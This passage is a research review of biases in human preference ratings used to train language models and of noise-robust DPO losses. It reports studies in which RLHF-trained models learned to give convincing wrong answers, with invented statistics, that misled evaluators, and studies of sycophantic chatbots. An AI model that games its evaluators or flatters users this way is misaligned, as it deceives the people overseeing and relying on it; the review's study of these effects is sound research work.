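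This test needs no gold labels, because the developer only has to know that the two versions have the same content. That can be hard to ensure. If a padded answer includes a new example, its content has changed as well as its length. Ghafouri and colleagues warn about the same problem in the wording of questions, because asking whether a response is "accurate and complete" instead of "accurate" adds a second criterion.

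Their PluriHarms analysis shows why the average matters as well as the size of individual swings. They compared pairs of requests that seemed to ask for the same thing in different words. For two requests about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave harm scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost equal, at 48 and 49. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. Adding raters would smooth out the individual swings in the first pair but would not remove the gap between the averages in the second. However, there were only three such pairs, and one researcher decided that the requests in each were equivalent.

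### Payment and influence

A rater who sincerely prefers padded answers and one who wants to make the chatbot long-winded would react to an edit in the same way. They should react differently if the developer truthfully tells a random group of raters that one batch won't be used in training. In the earlier case, a bloc of 32% always votes for B, so A gets only half the votes. If the bloc has no other motive, its members can vote honestly on this batch, and A's share should return to 73%. Under a sincere shared bias, A would stay at 35%. Hostile raters might also stop mislabeling if they believe the announcement.

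Detecting raters who cut corners for money takes a different test, such as offering a bonus for correct labels on pairs whose correct labels are already known. The results are harder to interpret. If accuracy improves, the raters may have been misreporting, or they may now be looking harder at questions they had honestly misjudged. If accuracy doesn't change, they may believe what they report, or the bonus may be too small.

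Sometimes raters' influence already varies, so the developer doesn't have to change it. *Catch Me if I Can* (2020) describes a statistical test for settings in which people rank one another's work and can help their own submission by ranking a rival low. The test measures how much each reviewer's ranking affects the outcome for that reviewer's own work, and compares the result with what other possible patterns of authorship would give. It keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, and detects manipulation better when impartial rankings are also available. Hired raters seldom have their own answers among those being rated, so a developer adapting this test would need a record of what the raters stand to gain.

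### What the labels alone cannot settle

Tests 2 to 4 all rely on something besides the choices themselves, such as an answer key or a judgment that two versions have the same content. Collecting a great many choices and looking for the simplest explanation of them would be easier, but it fails for reasons Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

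A person can be modeled as a reward function, which is what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward function fits them if paired with a suitable planner, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed actions. A rater who picks answer B might value confident prose and choose perfectly, value correctness and misjudge it, or dislike B and choose the worst answer every time. More observation doesn't help, since the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

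The usual response is to prefer simple explanations, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. But once a program describes a person's actions, adding that the person wanted exactly those actions takes very little extra code. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner takes just as little and leaves the actions unchanged, so simplicity can't even distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite. These results hold for any reasonable programming language. The further claim that the realistic account of human values and biases is more complicated than the absurd ones rests on informal arguments.

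People often recognize one another's biases and agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could learn these from behavior alone. They call these normative assumptions and see them as the way to make progress. For ratings, the assumption can be modest, such as that padding doesn't make a false statement true. Almost everyone would accept that, but it still has to come from something other than the ratings.

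*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves a statistical version of the limit. In its model, the chance that a label is flipped depends on both the item and its true label, and the two flip rates for each item add up to at most ρ, which is less than 1. For any learning method and any number of noisy labels, there is a case in which the method's expected error rate exceeds the best possible one by at least ρ/16.

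The proof compares two cases in which ρ is 0.4. In the first, unbiased raters would choose A 62.5% of the time, and a bias turns a fifth of the votes for A into votes for B. In the second, unbiased raters would choose A only 37.5% of the time, and a bias turns a fifth of the votes for B into votes for A. The recorded vote is 50–50 in both cases, although A is the right choice in the first and B in the second. Other items with perfectly certain labels don't help distinguish the cases, because the flip rate on this item can't be inferred from the rate on those.

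The guaranteed damage is small, at 2.5 percentage points when ρ is 0.4. Im and Grigas also prove an upper limit for ordinary training of about 3ρ, which is 120 points here, too high to exclude any outcome. Their theorem shows that some error can be impossible to remove, but a developer can't use it to estimate how much a particular dataset contains. The theorem applies to learning from noisy labels alone, and Im and Grigas see it as a reason to obtain clean ones.

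Random flips are easier to deal with, partly because of how developers collect comparisons. Bakshi and Maity (2023) prove in *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates* that when flips depend only on the true label and their rates are unknown, the best rule for predicting clean labels is recoverable only if there are two equally common classes. Preference pairs meet this condition if the developer shuffles which answer appears first, since the first answer is then the better one half the time. As long as the flips don't depend on content and aren't too frequent, the developer can learn which answers are better without knowing the flip rate.

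### Held-out labels, explanations and drift

Developers commonly test a reward model on held-out labels, ratings set aside before training. If the same raters supplied both the training and held-out labels, a model scores higher on this test when it has learned their bias. On the coin pair, a reward model that correctly prefers A matches 35% of the held-out labels, while one that prefers B matches 65%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about any distortion that affects the whole pool of raters.

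Even random label errors can leave a reward model's accuracy almost unchanged. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data after randomly swapping between 0 and 50% of the labels, then tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at about 16% swapped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

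Wu also found that the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped at random. A reward model can therefore come to rely more on length even though the raters' preference for it hasn't changed, so a reward model's biases are poor evidence of its raters' biases. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, 40% of the smaller model's preferences reversed, compared with 23% for the 30% with the largest gaps. Errors on close pairs can evidently be harmful.

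Asking raters to explain their choices may not separate considered judgments from careless ones, because people often justify choices they didn't make. In a study by Wu, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the switch, this person praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

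A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a rater had that reason, or any reason, when choosing. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were wrong or random. Participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, and some of the justifications matched the answer they had originally chosen. The 91% also doesn't measure how many labels are wrong in ordinary datasets, where nobody switches the answers.

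Changes in preferences over time are another possible clue. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that strain leads raters to favor comforting answers. They would look for preferences that change during a session, or that change for many raters at once after a shared event such as a surge of disturbing material. Their hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. Datasets often include timestamps, but they less often identify raters and almost never record what else a rater had seen that day. Only companies with such records can test the most direct prediction, that a rater's liking for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing content.

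No measurements support the proposal yet. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan an audit of model responses that outsiders could run. It would use 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five responses to each prompt from every model. They would measure, for example, how much a response validates the user's feelings before offering advice, and they expect the pattern to be strongest on the distressing prompts. A planned pilot would compare three successive versions of an open model, Tulu 3, to see whether these measures are reliable. The pilot can't show that strained raters caused any pattern it finds, because OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the ratings for the new comparisons used to train Tulu 3.

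## How far length, confidence, agreement and fluency move human ratings

Most of the evidence on length comes from large collections of votes. The answers people voted on also differed in accuracy, tone and layout, so researchers had to separate the influences statistically. Researchers have run experiments on confidence, agreement and fluent mistakes. These come closer to the edit test, although some did not keep the content of the answers the same.

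### Length

The best-known estimate comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that ran the leaderboard added length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula it used for ranking models:

P(A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B + g × L + formatting terms)

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of the two models, and L is the difference in length between the answers divided by their combined length. One unit of L is a standard deviation, roughly the usual gap between two answers. The votes determine both g and the models' scores.

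LMSYS estimated the coefficient for length at 0.249, which means the longer of two otherwise equal answers gets 56% of the votes. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were about a tenth as large (0.019 to 0.031). After LMSYS adjusted for length and formatting, the small model GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

If all of that 0.249 were bias, it would be far smaller than the 1.62 in the coin example. A shorter answer with a true advantage of 1 would get 68% of the votes instead of 73%. An answer with a true advantage of only 0.2 would drop from 55% to 49% and lose its majority. A bias of this size therefore matters most when the two answers are close in quality. But some of the 0.249 is probably deserved. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes it longer and may also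 make it better.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tried to separate length from quality in PRISM, a dataset for which participants in late 2023 wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a scale from 1 to 100. They analyzed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people in 35 countries. They compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote each answer, where the answer appeared on the screen and eleven other features of the text. Answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher on average, the strongest association of any feature. The equivalent figure for relevance to the prompt was 3.69 points.

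Later in each conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model, so differences between models could not affect the result. The figure for length fell to 1.84 points, still well beyond chance. Chen and colleagues also used the first-round weights of all the features to predict which answer a participant would prefer, and were right 54.8% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Two answers from the same model can still differ in accuracy, though, and PRISM has no answer key to check them against.

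PRISM also contains some evidence about why people like longer answers. Participants rated the answers they had chosen on several qualities, and tended to rate longer ones as more factual and informative. The density of names and numbers, a crude measure of how much information an answer contains, had almost no association with those ratings. Raters may therefore be using length as a sign of substance. But the typical PRISM answer had only 57 words, and at that length an extra sentence often adds useful information.

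The preference for longer answers is widespread but not universal. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other ratings. Using a participant's own history or stated priorities improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what participants liked in general improved them by 1.11. This is consistent with participants mostly sharing the same tastes, although six conversations per person are too few to measure individual taste well.

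People who rated newer models also preferred longer answers. *PRISM-X* (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later. After adjustment for traits such as sycophancy, each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57. That would raise a 50% chance of being chosen to 61%.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) compared models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1, by offering people a second answer in the middle of their own conversations. An answer that was 2,000 tokens (perhaps 1,500 words) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. About 89% of the users had a college degree, so the preference isn't confined to less educated raters. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful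 thought, but adds that some unmeasured difference between the answers could explain the preference.

The most recent large analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), found a weaker association. It used 127,092 votes on 116 models, including GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Chatbot Arena. One standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's odds of winning by 8.3%, enough to turn an even split into 52%. Bold text raised the odds by 11.0% and varied vocabulary by 16.8%. The French study measured differences in length in another way and had different voters, so its weaker result doesn't show that people have become less impressed by length since 2024.

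The French votes suggest that extra length matters less once answers are already long. Among answers of below-median length, a standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports a similar pattern in earlier models, where quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. A single coefficient for length may therefore understate the effect of an extra paragraph in a short answer and overstate it in a long one.

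Zilinskas and colleagues also checked whether adjusting for presentation gave a better ranking of the models. If presentation only misled voters, the adjusted ranking should agree more closely with tests of ability that don't depend on votes, but it did not. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.703, a difference that chance could explain, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.635. The adjustment may have removed signs of real quality along with the bias. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating the two would require an experiment that holds the content fixed.

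In some datasets, chosen answers are barely longer than rejected ones. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. But most pairs contained answers of similar length, so raters had few chances to favor the longer one. The small average difference is therefore weak evidence that raters are indifferent to length.

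### Confidence

Hosking and colleagues ran the main experiment on confidence. They instructed language models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. For other answers, they requested simple or complex language or gave no special instruction. The tasks were summarizing news articles, describing products and explaining how to do something. Crowdworkers who couldn't see the instructions then checked 1,500 answers for errors. A second group scored overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers sounded.

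The instructions could have changed how many errors the answers contained, so Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the rates of factual error were:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers marked an error | Hosking and colleagues found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
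| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Assertive answers had about twice as many errors as cautious ones, yet crowdworkers marked errors in them less than a third as often. The gap between actual and marked errors widened both because assertive answers had more errors and because crowdworkers caught a smaller share of them. The crowdworkers' marks amounted to 57% of the errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary answers and 9% in assertive ones. The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they had a way to find the mistakes.

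This experiment did not hold quality fixed. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, and 24% of them were refusals, compared with 3.5% of ordinary answers. The comparison with a careful check partly makes up for this, because it measures crowdworkers against the errors actually present. However, the "experts" had also proposed the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The percentages in the last column also come from small counts, about 14 of 57 assertive answers and 6 of 48 cautious ones, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

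Hosking and colleagues had expected complex language to work in the same way, by making the writer seem intelligent, but they found no significant difference in how often crowdworkers marked factual errors in simple and complex answers. Their own careful checks found somewhat fewer errors in the complex ones. Complexity did affect judgments of repetition, which crowdworkers marked in 3.2% of complex answers and the careful checks found in 15.2%. Neither complexity nor assertiveness significantly affected how often crowdworkers reported contradictions, irrelevant material or bad formatting. Confidence therefore influenced fairly specific judgments, and a developer can't assume that every impressive feature of style hides every kind of error.

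More confident answers also received higher overall scores. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality scores, compared with 0.53 for complexity. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may simply sound more assured. In a separate analysis of 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores with the errors that other crowdworkers had marked. Refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors much less. Raters therefore tend to penalize confident mistakes lightly when comparing answers, because they often miss them and give little weight to those they notice.

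First impressions may explain part of this. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers gave it the lower overall score more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. But they also marked more factual errors in these answers, even though the truth of a statement doesn't depend on the question. They seem to have decided that an answer was bad and then found other faults in it. An assured tone could have the opposite effect by making a good first impression.

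The models in these experiments date from 2023. Some later analyses look at tone, which is related to confidence but distinct from it. *Sentiment Control*, from Arena (the organization behind Chatbot Arena), used an AI model to label the tone of answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. These win rates are unadjusted, so the more cheerful models may also have been better.

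Other data suggest that some kinds of restraint barely lower ratings. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues separated phrases expressing caution or a caveat from refusals. The cautious phrases had almost no association with ratings (0.05 points), while refusal language lowered them by 2.14 points. However, the cautious phrases were chosen to capture concern about harm, not doubt about whether a claim is true. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that voters in general arena data didn't appear to favor politer answers, although raters in other datasets did. The effect of tone evidently depends on who is rating and what they asked for.

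### Agreement

An AI system that tells people what they want to hear is called sycophantic. Its answer can agree with an opinion stated in the prompt or with the opinion of the person rating it. The two opinions are the same when people rate answers to their own questions, but can differ when a company pays someone to rate answers to other people's questions. Suppose a user writes, "Heads must be due by now, right?" A rater may pick the answer that says yes because they also believe in the law of averages, or because it is friendlier to the user, even though they know it is wrong.

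Raters' preference for answers that support their own views can cancel out, but a preference for answers that agree with the user does not, because raters on both sides of an issue can share it. If half the raters support a policy and half oppose it, their preferences for their own side will roughly balance. The preference for one's own view becomes a shared bias only where most raters hold the same view, as they might with a common misconception about probability.

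Sharma and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the problem by analyzing existing preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Chen and colleagues cite that work for the finding that people prefer responses that agree with the user, and Hosking and colleagues cite it for the finding that training on preferences can sacrifice truthfulness. Where raters wrote their own prompts, they were also the users, so agreement with the user can't be separated from agreement with the rater. Sharma and colleagues also ran studies with human judges, but the model in those studies was explicitly told to deceive, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The studies therefore show that people can fall for a deliberately misleading answer, but not how often ordinary answers mislead them.

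In later experiments, the rater has usually been the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI in two studies, one with hypothetical exchanges and one with live chats. In both, participants rated the sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality. They also said they were 13% more likely to use that AI again for similar questions.

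Those higher ratings were errors if ratings are meant to measure how much a response later benefits the user. The same paper found that sycophantic AI made people less willing to act for others' good and more dependent on the AI.

A sycophantic AI might also be warmer or more fluent than the one it is compared with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) controls for this by giving all its AI systems the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. One affirmed the user's views, and another stayed neutral and presented several perspectives. In two of the studies, a third AI questioned the user's views. The neutral version matters because comparing an agreeable AI only with a challenging one can't show whether people reward agreement or punish criticism.

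*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) hints that people may penalize objectivity as well as reward flattery. Participants discussed everyday topics with an AI that had an objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic persona, or with a baseline version. They rated the objective persona as less respectful than all three others, including the baseline. If they had only been rewarding flattery, the objective persona should not have scored below a neutral baseline. But ordinary chatbots may already be somewhat agreeable, in which case the baseline wasn't neutral.

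People averaged 3.57 exchanges per discussion with the objective persona and 3.28 with the strongly sycophantic one, so objectivity didn't put them off talking. The odds that their confidence dropped were about five times as high with the objective persona as with the baseline. A drop could be an improvement for someone who was overconfident, but *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* notes that participants' changes of opinion were not necessarily moves toward a correct view. Ratings of respect are also not preference labels, so we can't tell from these results how often the objective persona would lose a direct comparison.

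PRISM data allow a test of whether raters favor answers that agree with their own outlook. Participants had described themselves before the conversations began, and Chen and colleagues measured how similar each answer was to that description. In pairs of answers from the same model, similarity was not associated with ratings. This null result is weak evidence because the measure captures shared subject matter more than shared opinion. For example, an answer that criticizes a person's religion would resemble a self-description that mentions it.

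A developer could test whether raters reward agreement with the user or with themselves by asking raters for their opinions in advance, then randomly changing the opinion in the prompt while keeping both answers the same. If the votes changed with the prompt, raters would be rewarding agreement with the user. If the votes matched the raters' own opinions, recruiting people with a wider range of views would help.

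### Fluent wrong answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) generated answers with deliberate flaws, so they knew which ones were wrong, and had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Raters could reasonably mark down an answer that was too short to be useful, but if the standard is correctness, they should not have rated a false answer above a true one with bad grammar.

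Wen and colleagues measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers before and after it is trained on feedback. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model picked one of two possible answers and argued for it, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which was correct. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests.

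For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model on a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and another on a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests. Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions in each task without knowing whether they came from the model before or after training. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right:

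| Task and source of reward | False positives before | False positives after | All judgments wrong, before | All judgments wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading setup and by 18.3 in programming, while the models barely improved at either task. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise reflects more convincing wrong answers rather than a change in correctness.

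Inattention is a poor explanation for these results. The same evaluators judged both sets of answers without knowing which was which, so carelessness should have affected both. Someone who guessed on the reading task would have accepted a wrong answer no more than half the time, and someone who always agreed with the model would have accepted every wrong answer both before and after training. Neither habit would explain the rise from 41% to 65%. Evaluators also earned $3 instead of $1.50 for a correct judgment on the reading task, and Wen and colleagues had already dismissed people who did badly in practice rounds or simply agreed with the model.

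The evaluators' effort didn't fall. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both sets. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The rise in mistakes was widespread. Between 71% and 76% of evaluators made more mistakes after training in the reading setups, as did 90% in programming, although there were only ten programmers.

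One evaluator wrote that they accepted a wrong answer because "statement and statistics" supported it, but the trained model had invented the statistics. Before training, the model also made up evidence, but much of it was irrelevant, and the model sometimes argued for both answers. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their flaws were harder to see. On the reading task, evaluators also became more likely to accept wrong answers with complete confidence.

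The programming result had a different cause, and calling it fluency is misleading. The later programs were harder to read than the earlier ones, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program relied on testing it, and they tended to write a few simple tests. One wrong program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Testing simple cases was common among evaluators, whose verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49). The correlation between two evaluators' verdicts was only slightly higher, at 0.63.

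Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers instead of imperfect approvals. Those models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the models learned to exploit evaluators' habits from the approval reward, not from training in general.

Researchers dispute how far this applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88% of questions were unanswerable. The reward model received none of the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can learn little except how to sound correct. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic because human judges often lack information too.

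In the Chatbot Arena setup, Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed near 50%. They didn't repeat the human study or test the other reading setup. They agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism is mainly about how often normal training produces convincing falsehoods, and it doesn't undo the finding that evaluators accepted some wrong answers much more readily than others.

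The evaluators had three minutes to judge a passage of several thousand words, which was too little time to read it carefully, so they had to rely partly on the argument in front of them. The experiment shows what people rely on when they can't check everything, and that they tend to rely on the same things. It used small models from an earlier generation, so the exact percentages are best treated as historical results, but the time limit is a more important qualification for anyone judging a set of ratings.

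### How the features overlap

Real answers usually differ in more than one of these features. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, answers that sounded complex also tended to sound assertive, and the cautious answers were shorter. *PRISM-X* found that fine-tuning a model to suit individual users made its answers more sycophantic and about 297 characters longer, up from an average of 879. A rater who picks such an answer could be responding to its length, its agreeableness or both.

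Because these features overlap, the estimate for any one of them depends on which others the analysis includes. In the Chatbot Arena analysis, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 when LMSYS did not control for length and 0.031 when it did. Most of the apparent preference for lists could therefore be a preference for long answers, which contain more lists. In the French data, Zilinskas and colleagues estimated that bold text raised the odds of winning by 27% when they considered it without other formatting, by 19% when they included headings and lists, and by 11% after they added length and language. None of these numbers is the true effect of bold text, because answers that use it also differ from the rest in ways that nobody measured.

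Small biases toward different features can also add up, since the Bradley–Terry formula sums them into a single shift in perceived quality. By the French estimates, an answer one standard deviation ahead in each of length, bold text, headings and variety of vocabulary would get 60% of the votes against an otherwise equal rival, though none of these features alone would give it more than 54%. Some of that advantage may be deserved, especially for varied vocabulary, which could reflect more specific content.

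Datasets differ in which features vary enough to matter. *Feedback Forensics* found structured formatting far more often in general arena data than in PRISM, which concentrates on questions about values, so even a strong preference for headings would hardly show in PRISM. The length of the conversation may matter too. In the French data, bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 3.1% after several. The associations for length and vocabulary fell much less. Perhaps people notice layout less as they get absorbed in a conversation, but those who chose to continue may also have been different users with different questions.

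Correcting for length alone can make a model worse in other ways, because the features overlap. When Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalized length during training in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the model's answers became shorter, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

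## Applying a noise-robust loss

A developer who suspects wrong labels can keep the dataset as it is and change the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimize. Most losses made for this purpose are variants of DPO. They need no new ratings and usually little extra computing, so they are natural to try first. Most were designed for labels flipped at random. When raters share a bias, whether such a loss helps depends on which way it moves the model on pairs where most raters picked the wrong answer.

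### One flip rate for every pair

Let L be the ordinary DPO penalty for a recorded label, L′ the penalty for the opposite label, and e the flip rate that the developer assumes. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two penalties:

conservative DPO loss = (1 − e) × L + e × L′

Each label then counts as most of a vote for the recorded answer and a small part of a vote for the other one. This keeps the model from becoming too certain of any single label. Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the second term instead of adding it, and rescale the result. They call their version robust DPO, or rDPO:

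rDPO loss = ((1 − e) × L − e × L′) / (1 − 2e)

If labels actually flip with probability e, the average of this loss equals the penalty L for the true label. The L′ terms cancel, and the coefficients of L add up to ((1 − e)² − e²) / (1 − 2e), which equals 1. With enough data, training on flipped labels therefore minimizes the same average penalty as training on clean ones, but the random error is larger. Under the bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove, keeping the error constant takes about 1.6 times as many labels at a flip rate of 10% as it does with clean labels, and 25 times as many at 40%.

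What each loss does to a majority follows from a short calculation. Suppose a fraction p of many labels on one pair favor B, and let q be the model's probability for B. The average penalty under ordinary DPO is p × (−ln q) + (1 − p) × (−ln(1 − q)), which is smallest when q equals p. Conservative DPO replaces p in this expression with p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and rDPO replaces it with (p − e) / (1 − 2e), so these are the values of q that the two losses fit. Measured from an even split, they are

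conservative DPO: q − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (p − ½)

rDPO: q − ½ = (p − ½) / (1 − 2e)

As long as e is below 50%, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so conservative DPO shrinks the majority and rDPO enlarges it, but neither changes which answer has the majority. The formulas apply to a model that can fit each pair separately, whereas a real model has to use the same features for many pairs.

On the coin pair, 65% of raters choose B, the wrong answer. The last row of the table shows the case the losses were designed for, in which raters judge by true quality and 10% of the labels then flip at random.

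| What is wrong with the labels | Assumed e | Recorded votes for B | Conservative DPO fits | rDPO fits | Votes for B by true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bias | 10% | 65% | 62% | 68.75% | 27% |
| Shared bias | 20% | 65% | 59% | 75% | 27% |
| Shared bias | 30% | 65% | 56% | 87.5% | 27% |
| Random flips | 10% | 31.5% | 35% | 27% | 27% |

With random flips, rDPO recovers the true share, while conservative DPO moves a little further from it. When raters share a bias, rDPO amplifies their mistake. At an assumed flip rate of 20%, it puts B ahead by 1.10 points, when A is actually ahead by 1.

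Xu and colleagues' comparison of training steps explains where the extra certainty comes from. In ordinary DPO, the less probable a label is under the model, the harder it pushes the model toward that label. Conservative DPO subtracts e from that push, and rDPO adds e / (1 − 2e), which is 0.125 when e is 10%. rDPO adds the same amount for every label, but 65 labels in 100 push toward B and only 35 toward A, so together the additions push the model further toward B.

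The usual ways of choosing e don't help. Chowdhury and colleagues propose tuning it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. If the same raters supplied the held-out labels, 65% of those also favor B, and the best value is zero. Gold labels would favor A, but with conservative DPO a developer could then at most raise e toward 50%, where the loss fits an even split on every pair. Estimating e from how often raters disagree, with every disagreement treated as a slip, is worse. Two raters agree on the coin pair about 55% of the time, which corresponds to a flip rate of 35%, and at that setting rDPO fits a 100% preference for B.

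Using a single value of e above one half doesn't work either. Setting e to 82.5% in the rDPO formula turns 65% for B into 27%, but it also reverses every other verdict in the dataset, including those the raters got right.

Some developers vary the smoothing by how strongly raters say they prefer an answer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss that gives the chosen answer a target probability ranging from 95% for "significantly better" to 65% for "negligibly better", which corresponds to e between 5% and 35% in conservative DPO. Afsharrad and colleagues object that these numbers are arbitrary and propose learning the boundaries between the categories from data. A shared bias poses a further difficulty, because if B's three polished paragraphs thoroughly convince a rater, that rater's label would get the least smoothing.

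When the errors are random flips, experimental results roughly match the formulas. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons after randomly flipping 10 to 30% of the labels. They compared its answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% would mean the flips did no harm. Given the true flip rate, rDPO averaged 45.3% and conservative DPO 36.8%, while ordinary DPO averaged 40.7%. A developer who knows that a script has swapped some columns therefore has good reason to use rDPO.

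### A flip rate for each pair

A loss needs more than one flip rate to change which answer wins on some pairs and not on others. FA-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, estimates a rate for each pair. Its fitted probability follows the rDPO formula, with the pair's own rate in place of e. At a rate of 50%, the pair has no influence on training, and above 50%, FA-DPO can reverse which answer wins. Whether it reverses the right pairs depends on which patterns of flips its model can represent.

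The features in that model don't show which answer is longer. The length features are the average length of the two answers and the absolute difference between their lengths. If A has 15 words and B has 215, the features are 115 and 200, whichever answer is correct. Xu and colleagues chose features with this property deliberately, because the order of the answers in a corrupted pair carries no reliable information. They also had in mind that long answers are tiring to read and so lead to more mistakes. With these features, the model can represent that some pairs are harder to judge, but not that raters favor the longer answer. The other two kinds of feature, based on the probabilities and scores the language model assigns to the answers, are also averages and absolute differences.

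A developer could express "longer wins" by giving labels that favor the longer answer a different flip rate from labels that favor the shorter one. But with the ratings alone, the developer couldn't distinguish such a rate from a real advantage of long answers, for the reasons that Im and Grigas and others give.

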